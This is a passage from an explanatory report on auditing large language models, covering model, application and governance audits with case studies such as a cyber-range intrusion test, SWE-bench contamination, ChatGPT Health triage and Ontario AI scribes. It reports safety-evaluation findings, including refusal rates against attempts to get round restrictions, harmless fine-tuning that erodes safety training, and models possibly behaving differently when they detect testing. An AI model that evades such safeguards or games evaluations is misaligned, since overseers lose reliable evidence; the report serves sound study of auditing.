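Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in real life. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it. The test does not show whether the models could avoid being noticed or what damage they could do afterwards. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, although the models still had no passwords.

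Some conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are, and the AI Security Institute calls its findings on the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access, and software built around a model can improve its performance. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models. The firm then combined the model with cheap additional software, and the result undercut the ranking.

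An auditor can conclude more from a success in such a test than from a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all twelve runs, so it is capable of doing so under these conditions. The institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so its failures do not show that it is incapable of breaking in.

The Zero Energy test also illustrates the two purposes of a model audit. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, so the results came early enough to influence the safeguards, although nothing published establishes that they did. OpenAI disclosed its own "Critical" rating at launch, but companies building on the model could not read the institute's findings until two weeks later.

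### Whether a test measures what it should

The main conceptual objection to model audits concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. For example, TruthfulQA scores a model's truthfulness as a percentage, but Mökander and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean the model will be truthful in a specialised field. A model could correctly answer questions about common health myths and still invent the side effects of a rare drug.

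Realists and relativists also disagree about what the test should measure. Realists hold that a statement about the natural world is true or false whoever judges it, while relativists hold that truth depends on the conventions of a particular setting, so they may disagree about whether a given answer is a mistake. Fairness raises a similar problem because some mathematical definitions of it conflict, so a model that satisfies one must fail another.

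Mökander and colleagues give a pragmatist reply. Courts decide whether statements are true without first settling what truth is, and auditors can do the same. They should judge a measure by how well it works in practice and keep improving it. Mökander and colleagues accept that auditors may never solve all the problems of construct validity, but argue that some measures are clearly better than others and that society should address urgent problems without waiting for philosophers to agree.

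This is a convincing answer to disputes about definitions. But a test can also fail when everyone agrees on what it should measure. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It contained 500 problems from real software projects. A model received a description of a fault and changed the code, and it passed if the new code passed a set of hidden tests. Few people would dispute that it is sensible to check whether the code works.

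OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark in 2024, with three experts checking each problem. For the new review, at least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some hidden tests, for instance, rejected correct repairs that did not use a particular function name, even though the instructions never mentioned that name.

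That comes to about 82 problems out of 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Higher scores might only have meant that a model had seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. The projects were public, so providers had probably collected the answers in their training data. One OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve fairly.

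The bad tests lowered models' scores, and the leaked answers raised them. An auditor could not correct the scores by a fixed amount, because the effect of the leak depended on each model's training data.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. This time some of the tests were also too lenient and passed incomplete repairs.

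The pragmatist can fairly reply that measures improve this way: people used one, found that it failed and looked for a better one. But finding the faults in SWE-bench Verified took about 18 months and a great deal of expert labour, and OpenAI had been using such scores to track capabilities under its safety framework. A model auditor should therefore check the test as well as the model, by reading a sample of failures and looking for leaked answers. Private test problems are less likely to leak, but their quality is harder for outsiders to check.

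Even in a well-designed test, models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. High scores also may not carry over to real work, as two UK government bodies caution about cybersecurity in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026).

### Which version of the model to audit

Mökander and colleagues place the model audit after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text, and before adaptation. They count several later steps as adaptation, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the provider uses people's ratings of the model's answers to improve them. Read literally, this means an auditor would test the model before the provider had trained it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

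That timing suited benchmarks such as BIG-bench, which researchers had designed mainly for pre-trained models. It is too early for today's models, because companies train them heavily between pre-training and release. For example, OpenAI used new training techniques to make Astra refuse more requests for forbidden help with hacking. On OpenAI's own test set of attempts to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who examined Astra straight after pre-training could not have measured the effect of those techniques.

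The auditor therefore needs to test the version that the provider intends to release, after the last round of training. An earlier test is still useful for the first purpose of the audit because it gives the provider more time to correct faults, but its results may not apply to the model that customers receive.

The auditor also has to measure abilities and refusals separately. Testing with the safeguards off shows what a person could do after getting past the refusals, while testing with them on shows how hard it is to get past them. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate means that about one in twelve attempts was not refused, and an attacker can try more than once.

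Finally, refusals can depend on who is asking. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. An auditor who reports a refusal rate therefore has to state which version of the model and which kind of account it applies to.

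## Application audits: examining the products built on a model

Model audits usually finish before anyone has turned the model into a product. A company building a medical assistant, for example, may later give the model instructions, connect it to a drug database and filter its answers. These additions are part of the product's configuration, which is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour in use. The configuration can make the model safer or more dangerous, so auditors also need to examine the finished product.

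An application audit combines a functionality audit of the product's purpose with an impact audit of its effects. Mökander and colleagues would use application audits more selectively than audits of the developer or the model. They want auditors to publish at least a summary of the results, because public registers give companies a reason to fix problems and help regulators decide when to act.

### Checking what the product is for

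The functionality auditor first asks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical. Software that helps landlords screen out tenants of a certain ethnicity should not go on sale, however accurate it is.

The legal requirements for an application can differ between countries. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the example of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write the notes. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered with the UK's medicines regulator as medical devices. An auditor in England would therefore check the register before assessing the quality of the notes.

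The application auditor then compares the product with the provider's list of intended uses and with the model's known limits. Suppose a model auditor has found that a model often gets drug doses wrong, and a downstream developer advertises an assistant that recommends doses. The application auditor would check how the developer has dealt with this weakness, perhaps by making the assistant take every dose from a database. The comparison can also expose developers who exaggerate what their products can do.

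In their 2024 version, Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that this check depends on the other two audits. The provider must define the intended uses for the governance audit and document the limits for the model audit. Without that information, a functionality auditor could compare the product with little besides the developer's own claims.

### Checking what the product does to people

The impact auditor looks only at the product's inputs, its outputs and the people it affects, not at its purpose or design. A product with a respectable purpose can still do harm. For example, a company might buy hiring software to make its decisions fairer and find that the software rejects more older applicants than its managers did. If the auditor finds an unacceptable effect, the developer has to redesign the product or withdraw it.

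Mökander and colleagues want evidence from before and after launch. Before launch, the developer can test the product in a sandbox, a controlled setting that imitates the real one. A tester could send the hiring software pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's age. But people may behave differently once the product is in use. If applicants learn that the software favours certain phrases, they will all start using them, and the software will no longer tell good candidates from bad ones.

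The developer therefore also needs a written impact assessment, which works through plausible situations that the sandbox leaves out. For a medical assistant, these might include a patient who describes symptoms in a second language or a parent asking on behalf of a child. The auditor mainly checks that the developer did this work properly, without having to repeat all of it, and that the developer has a plan for monitoring the product after launch and procedures for fixing or reporting failures.

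### Monitoring after launch

A continuous monitoring program raises an alert, or steps in, when the product's outputs exceed a preset tolerance. Choosing a sensible tolerance is hard because outputs also vary by chance. Suppose hiring software considers 50 men and 50 women a week, treats them identically and recommends about half of each. An alert set to go off when the two recommendation rates differ by more than five percentage points would do so by chance in about six weeks out of ten. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women a week, it would almost never go off by chance. A developer with few users may have to combine several months of results before an alert is good evidence of a problem.

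The tolerance should also depend on how serious a failure is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how the auditing firm Eticas turns a measured rate into a grade. Its example uses published results for an early version of GPT-4, not a live product. The test measured how often the model revealed an email address that someone had entered earlier. The model never revealed the address in response to a plain request, but it did so 51% of the time after one example of such a disclosure and 84% of the time after three.

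Eticas rates severity from 0 to 5 and gave these results 1, 4 and 5. The worst result determines the grade, which was E, the lowest. The average rate of 45% would have hidden that the model's protection collapsed under light pressure. Severity 5 starts at a rate of 60% for this kind of leak, but at 30% for personal data that the model memorised in training, because users don't know that the exposure is happening. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that in a regulated field a single leak may justify a higher severity rating.

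*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* describes the monitoring of a live product that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. A separate AI model read every conversation afterwards, rated the chatbot's answers as good, partial or inadequate, and flagged conversations for human review. Reviewers then read the full transcript of every conversation that had been flagged or had received negative feedback. Neurologists judged the most serious cases.

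This saves a lot of reading, but a model that reviews conversations afterwards cannot stop a bad answer from reaching a patient. It may also miss mistakes that the patient doesn't notice, so an auditor should read a random sample of the conversations the model did not flag.

### Toxic language and other harms that depend on the setting

Mökander and colleagues assign discrimination mainly to the application audit, along with the harms that arise when people trust a human-like system too much. They explain why using the example of toxic language.

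A model auditor can measure toxicity with a benchmark such as RealToxicityPrompts, which uses software to score the model's text. But people from different cultures and political groups disagree about what is toxic, and whether words are acceptable can depend on the setting. Members of a minority may affectionately call each other an old insult that would be abusive from a stranger. A chatbot that supports victims of harassment may need to repeat what the harasser wrote, whereas a bank's chatbot has no reason to.

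A provider that trains its model to avoid all such words can also suppress text by or about the people it wants to protect. The bank's auditor has an easier job because the auditor knows who will use the chatbot and for what purpose. The auditor can count unsuitable answers and interview customers about how the chatbot treated them.

This argument works best for products with a narrow purpose. A general chatbot may serve both the bank's customers and the victims of harassment, so auditing the product does not tell the auditor which standard to apply. The auditor would have to test the chatbot in several settings and report the results for each separately, much as a model auditor does.

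Discrimination depends on the setting in the same way. Excessive trust depends on the product's design as well as its users. People may rely more on medical advice from a friendly voice with a human name than on the same advice in a list of search results. An auditor can find out whether they do only by studying people as they use the product.

### When an auditor needs more than a customer's access

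Mökander and colleagues think a low level of access is usually enough for an application audit. An auditor can judge a product's legality from public documents, including the developer's claims and the user instructions. The auditor can measure the product's behaviour by sending it inputs through the ordinary interface, although some audits also require data that real users entered.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much different kinds of access help. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two groups, and gave them varying amounts of bias. Auditing programs then had to estimate each classifier's fairness gap:

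fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The number of queries and the size of the auditing program mattered more than whether the program had access to the classifier's internals. An auditor checking whether hiring software favours men may therefore learn more from another thousand test applications than from seeing the model's parameters.

Deeper access matters when the developer might cheat. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues had the auditing program detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. A dishonest hiring company could cheat this way by reporting a similar man's score for a female test applicant. Access to the model's internal calculations proved decisive, though this experiment also used small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models.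 An auditor who poses as an ordinary customer can avoid some of the risk, since the developer doesn't know which queries to falsify.

### An audit of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including advice on how urgently to see a doctor. OpenAI both provides the underlying model and develops the product. Two days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing the advice on urgency through the ordinary website for their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

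They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as cost made it hard to get care. This produced 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in all. Three doctors had decided the right level of urgency from clinical guidelines. For half of the cases they accepted only one answer, with these results:

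| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But all 64 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the product made no such errors in 128 responses. Combining the two sets lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%. The audit is good evidence that the product can miss an emergency that develops gradually, but weak evidence of how often it misses emergencies in general.

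Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a fault in a ChatGPT Health safety feature, a banner with details of a suicide helpline. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients ever triggered it. A model auditor would probably have missed this fault, because the banner is part of the product around the model.

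The researchers could not find out why the banner failed. They knew the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, but website users cannot change the model's settings or see what triggers the banner. They would have needed OpenAI's help to determine whether the fault lay in the model, a separate filter or how the two worked together.

They found no significant effect of race or sex, but could not rule one out. Their data were compatible with ChatGPT Health underestimating urgency for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than for white patients. More test cases would narrow that range without requiring extra access.

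OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people normally talk to ChatGPT about their health (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The researchers had made the product choose one of four levels, when in a normal conversation it could give more qualified advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a similar argument. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept this limitation, but reply that the product is unlikely to do better with real patients, who give less complete information than the scenarios did. Tests with invented patients cannot settle the disagreement, so an outside auditor would need access to a sample of the real conversations, which OpenAI holds.

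### An audit of AI scribes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario examined how the province had approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had sent every supplier the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals had judged the resulting notes. The auditors reviewed these judgements and did not run new tests.

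All 20 approved products made mistakes. Notes from 12 named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine products invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The suppliers won approval anyway because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A supplier could have scored zero for accuracy, security and control of bias and still earned 437 of the 530 points, well above the pass mark of 371. An auditor who tested only the products would have found the mistakes but not why doctors were being offered these products.

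The evidence about the products themselves is thinner. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes. The suppliers produced the notes on their own premises and had to sign a statement that they had not edited them, but they could still have run each recording several times and sent in the best result. Supply Ontario asked them to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results, so the audit could not establish whether the scribes work less well for patients with particular accents.

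Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible, replied that the errors had arisen in testing and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24 (2026). His point about doctors is fair, since a wrong drug name does no harm if the doctor corrects it. But the software did not have to make doctors confirm that they had read the notes, and the tests did not measure how many errors doctors would catch. The consultant Will Falk also objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He may be right, but someone would have to test the newer systems to find out.

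### Linking harm to a product that keeps changing

Neither audit followed real patients. Suppose ChatGPT Health tells a woman with severe asthma to see a doctor tomorrow, and she dies that night. She might have ignored the advice, or she might have stayed at home even without it. An auditor cannot attribute her death to the product without knowing what she would have done otherwise, and a transcript of the conversation cannot show that.

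Some effects are slower and less direct. Marsh's *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end* gives the example of AI tools that people use to make sexualised images of real women. Such images could help drive women out of public life, but so could many other kinds of harassment. Mökander and colleagues similarly note that researchers have struggled to determine whether Facebook's recommendation system causes political polarisation, and suggest that legislators may have to define which indirect effects count.

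An auditor can get better evidence by comparing similar groups with and without the product. If half of a region's clinics adopt an AI scribe a year before the rest, the auditor can compare prescribing errors in the two halves. But this works only if the scribe stays much the same for the year, which its developer may not be able to control.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how much such changes can matter. Facchini built a system that used language models to decide whether to invest in start-up companies, and varied only the founder's name and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

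The replacements for the retired models also favoured these founders, to varying degrees. So even when an audit's figures are out of date, it can still be a useful warning about the kind of bias to expect. Facchini tested models through the providers' programming interfaces in an invented setting, so the size of the change may differ in a real investment fund.

A fund using such a system might not know that anything had changed. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed their own deadlines in both cases that could be checked. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. Facchini recommends that every model response identify the version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. The version record would also help an auditor comparing clinics to separate results from before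 and after a change.

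## Why no single audit can stand in for the others

Three audits cost more than one, so providers and regulators have good reason to ask whether one thorough audit would do. Mökander and colleagues say that each of their three audits is necessary and that together they are sufficient. They don't set out the argument step by step, but it needs three claims:

1. Some risks are visible at only one layer.
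2. A good result at one layer does not imply a good result at another.
3. The three audits together cover enough of the risks.

A regulator could agree that every audit finds something the others miss and still think that three are too few.

### Risks that are visible at only one layer

Mökander and colleagues start from a list by Weidinger and colleagues, who divided more than 20 risks of language models into six areas. The 2023 article assigns them to the three audits as follows:

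| Risk area | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Helps indirectly | Finds some causes, such as biased training data | Main audit |
| Information hazards, such as leaks of private data | Checks how the provider chose its data and protected privacy | Measures how easily someone could extract training data | Checks whether the product infers private facts about users |
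| Misinformation | Helps indirectly | Tests truthfulness | Helps, but has no specific check |
| Malicious use | Checks licences and controls on access | Supplies results for licence terms | No specific role |
| Harm from trusting human-like systems | Helps indirectly | Helps, but has no specific check | Main audit |
| Automation and environmental harm | No specific role | No specific role | Checks effects on the environment, but not job losses |

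Most rows have an entry in more than one column, so the table alone only weakly supports the first claim. Specific failures are better support. A missing approval shows up in the company's records, memorised private data shows up in tests of the model, and the faulty helpline banner in ChatGPT Health shows up in tests of the product.

Gomez and colleagues likewise place organisational failures largely outside the scope of current model tests. "Only one layer" is still slightly too strong, because the audits partly overlap on training data and malicious use.

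### When a good result does not carry over

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of cases from group A and 11% of cases from group B. The overall error rate depends on how many cases come from each group:

| Setting | Share from group B | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model audit | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% | 2% |
| Clinic | 70% | 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% | 8% |

Both figures are correct for the same model, but the clinic gets four times as many mistakes as the model audit suggested. The clinic could calculate its own error rate if it had a separate rate for each group, but only if the auditor divided the cases in a way that matters to the clinic. If group B consists of patients who speak English as a second language, and the auditor never recorded anyone's first language, the clinic cannot do the calculation.

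A similar problem arises with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. If an agent fails on 1% of steps, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a 50-step task is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

To keep this chance below 5%, the agent must fail on no more than about one step in a thousand. However, real failures may not be independent. If they all happen in the same few tasks, the agent could fail in as few as 1% of tasks, and if no task contains more than one failure, it would fail in 50%. An auditor who has tested only single steps therefore knows very little about how often the agent fails whole tasks. The product may do better than calculated if its developer has added software that notices a failed step and repeats it.

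### Whether bias inside a model predicts bias in use

These calculations show that results can differ between layers, but not how often they do. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for bias. They distinguish intrinsic bias, measured in the model itself, from extrinsic bias, measured in a task. If intrinsic bias reliably predicted extrinsic bias, one test by a model auditor could cover every product built on the model.

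Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. A common measure of their bias checks which words have similar numbers:

association of a word = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

The embeddings count as biased if words for men have a higher association than words for women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made embeddings more and less biased, used them to train hundreds of models, and measured the models' bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to and in detecting hate speech in English or Spanish. They found no relationship between bias in the embeddings and bias in the models that held across tasks and languages. In the pronoun task, they found a moderate correlation with one type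 of embedding and none with another.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, ran a similar test on RoBERTa, an early pre-trained language model. They fine-tuned it to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and separately to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they reduced the model's intrinsic bias, added random noise to the model or skipped pre-training. These changes made little difference to bias in either task. However much intrinsic bias they removed, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography written with "he" as from one written with "she".

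The fine-tuning data explained much more. In the biography task, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's accuracy on those biographies relative to "he" biographies. Removing as much intrinsic bias as the researchers had removed for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Intrinsic and extrinsic bias did correlate before the researchers intervened, but Steed and colleagues attribute this mainly to similar stereotypes in both sets of data. However, balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies did not remove the bias either.

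Later work suggests that some of the missing correlation was a measurement problem. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had found a strong correlation, but measured intrinsic bias on a different dataset from the one used for the task. Intrinsic bias then explained only 2.5% of the variation in extrinsic bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' analysis with the same words in both measures. It found moderate to high correlations for the pronoun task, but still little or none for hate speech. So a model test may predict bias in use if it closely resembles that use, but a model auditor usually can't design such a test because nobody has chosen the uses yet.

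*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared standard bias tests with more realistic writing tasks. The paper calls the standard tests "trick tests" because they are designed to provoke biased answers. In one, the model must decide whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. For the realistic tasks, seven chat models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers counted how often the main character in each of 40 occupations was male or female, and calculated three measures of bias.

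Among the three versions of Meta's Llama 2, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a version at random. Three versions of one model are not much evidence, but Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern in four versions of a Google model. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so an audit of a storytelling product may be a poor guide to a language-learning product built on the same model.

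More recent evidence has revised this picture for products whose developers adapt a model with written instructions. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured how much more often each model chose an occupation when a sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she", both in the model's own predictions and in its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. For bias about age it was at least 0.98, but for nationality it was as low as 0.42.

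These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences for both measurements, taken from a benchmark that Lum and colleagues count as a trick test. The high correlations concern the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. Instructions cut the largest Llama model's average bias from 22% to 10%, but Falcon's only from 29% to 28%. The first measurement therefore showed which occupations the bias would affect, but not how strong it would be. Sivakumar and colleagues also do not claim that intrinsic bias causes bias after prompting.

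*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with weak links between bias in a model and bias in its products in some studies of fine-tuning, and stronger links in studies of prompting and summarising. A bad result in a model audit is therefore a good reason to check the products for the same bias, but a good result doesn't justify skipping that check.

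### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training

A downstream developer can also undo some of a provider's safety work by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two models that their providers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, to imitate a developer who only wants a more useful model. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 categories that the providers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and these are the numbers that received the worst score:

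| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 (5.5%) | 105 (31.8%) |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (16.1%) |

Another ordinary dataset, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect. Some categories, including malware and fraud, consistently worsened more than others, so an overall refusal rate could hide the worst changes.

Newer work has confirmed the finding. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that training on about 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Software that screens training data for toxic content can't prevent this, because the examples contain nothing toxic. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound. Across three models and four datasets, training on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks from single figures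 to as much as 87%. The highest rates came from recordings the researchers had specially selected, so an ordinary developer would probably see a smaller effect.

The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are a strong reason to repeat the safety tests on any product whose developer has fine-tuned the model, although the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on thousands of polite answers about mortgages, and its chatbot becomes more likely to help with fraud. The bank has no obvious reason to suspect this, and the provider's model audit cannot reveal it, because the auditor tested the model before the bank changed it.

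### Four ways to misread a correct finding

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a correct finding about one part. They describe four ways this can happen in audits of leading AI companies and argue that auditors should therefore examine the company as a whole.

They call one of these portfolio blindness. A provider rarely has just one model. Besides its public product, it may have research versions, previews for business partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor may correctly find that the public chatbot refuses to help with hacking, but miss another version that does help. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of models. Brundage and colleagues also suggest checking how the company uses its computing hardware, since heavy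 unexplained use could point to a model that nobody mentioned.

Configuration drift happens when the product changes after the audit but the model does not. Suppose an email assistant passes an audit while a person has to approve every message, and the developer later lets it send messages without approval. The audit report still accurately describes the old version. Small changes can matter too, such as a looser filter or a rule that sends some users' questions to a different model. The audited version may never have matched the public one if the auditor tested a trial version that the developer had set up differently.

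Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, a tool that reads a company's private files may be safe if it cannot send them anywhere, and a tool that posts on a public website may be safe if it has no access to secrets, but an agent with both tools can publish the files. Conversely, strong controls can make a product fairly safe even if the model has worrying abilities. Someone who tests only the parts could therefore underestimate or overestimate the product's risk.

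The last error is to assume that a company protects everything as well as its public product. The product may have secure passwords, usage limits and software that looks for abuse, while the computers that store the model's parameters are much easier to break into. Thieves who copied the parameters could bypass all the product's protections. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

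Brundage and colleagues say these errors are not rare, but they give no figures for how often auditors make them. Their case depends on reasoning and examples.

The four errors are a reason to use several kinds of audit, but three auditors can make them as easily as one. If the governance auditor reviews the approval of one version, the model auditor tests another and the developer builds on a third, all three reports can be favourable even though none of them applies to the product people use.

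### Why not audit only the applications?

Some of this evidence seems to support a simpler scheme in which auditors test only the products. People mostly encounter a model through a product, and the results of model tests often don't carry over to products. Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. and Lum et al. would agree at least in part, since both want researchers to measure bias in realistic uses.

Mökander and colleagues reply that this is a false choice, because auditors can check several stages of a supply chain. They add that providers remain responsible for foreseeable risks. This is a good reason to allow audits of providers, but it does not show that such audits are necessary. An advocate of application audits could agree that providers have duties and still think that testing products is the best way to check whether providers have met them.

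An application audit would miss harm that does not pass through the product it examines. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it on their own computers, and a provider's employees can misuse a model before its release.

Another problem is that there may be too many products to audit. If developers build 1,000 products on one model and auditors examine 50 of them, only the provider's checks protect users of the other 950. Mökander and colleagues recommend using application audits selectively, so many products would never have one under their scheme. A provider that corrects a fault in the model may also protect all 1,000 products at once, although the experiments by Steed and colleagues suggest that corrections for bias may not last through fine-tuning.

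Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it uses. That claim is too strong for audits that look for common mistakes. The Ontario auditors could establish that AI scribes had written down the wrong drugs without knowing anything about the models behind them.

Application auditors are more likely to need a model audit's findings when failures are rare. If an auditor tries 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A product that handles a million conversations a day could then fail about 3,000 times a day. An application auditor who knows from a model audit which requests cause trouble can test those requests directly and is more likely to find the failures.

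The objection is therefore right that auditors should measure harms such as discrimination in the products. It is much weaker for theft and dangerous capabilities, because people who would misuse the model may already have it by the time an auditor examines a product.

### Whether three audits are enough

Mökander and colleagues say in their appendix that the chosen audits are together sufficient to identify "the full range of risks" from language models. In the main text, they also make the weaker claim that the audits cover "a sufficiently large part" of a model's development and use while remaining practical.

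The authors admit that the audits do not capture job losses, which contradicts the stronger claim that the audits would identify the risks. They argue that such losses are not necessarily a failure of the technology, that less capable models would mean giving up large benefits, and that political reform is a better way to share the gains. These are reasonable arguments against expecting auditors to prevent job losses, but an audit can still identify a problem that only a government can solve.

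An application auditor could identify a small part of the job losses caused by AI by asking a translation tool's customers whether they had dismissed any translators. The total depends on thousands of products and on what employers do with them, and no auditor in the scheme is responsible for adding it up.

Separate audits can miss other harms in the same way. Suppose ten employers use different hiring programs, and each program has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The chance that all ten reject the same person is about one in ten million. If all ten programs depend on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%. An audit of any one program would find the same error rate in both cases. Auditors would have to compare the programs to discover that, in the second case, one in five good applicants is rejected by every employer.

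Brundage and colleagues also leave what they call structural risks out of their proposal, though they do not oppose auditing them. These risks arise as AI changes the systems around it, for example when people lose skills they no longer practise, or when a society suffers more from power cuts because it depends on AI.

Their proposal covers four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident that involved the most capable general-purpose systems and did very significant harm.

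Nobody appears to have published a similar check of the three-layered scheme. It would be worth doing, but it would have limits. People are more likely to report noticeable events, such as a leak or a dangerous answer, than a profession's slow loss of skills. Fitting an incident into a category also does not show that an auditor would have found the problem in time.

The weaker claim, that the three audits cover a large part of the risks, is more defensible, and auditors could extend that coverage in some areas, such as environmental harm. The impact auditor is supposed to consider a product's effects on the environment, but a provider uses a great deal of energy to train a model before any product exists. The 2023 article does not clearly assign this energy use to any audit. A governance auditor already has access to the provider's records and could fairly easily check electricity use too.

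## How findings pass from one audit to another

Mökander and colleagues argue that the three audits give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. Each audit has to produce output that people at another layer can use, and those people have to take it into account. Mökander and colleagues describe these links only briefly and do not set a format or deadline for any of them.

### What passes between the audits

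| What passes | Who sends it | Who receives it | Decision it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and prohibited uses | Provider, which defines them for the governance audit | Downstream developer and application auditor | Whether the product is a suitable use of the model |
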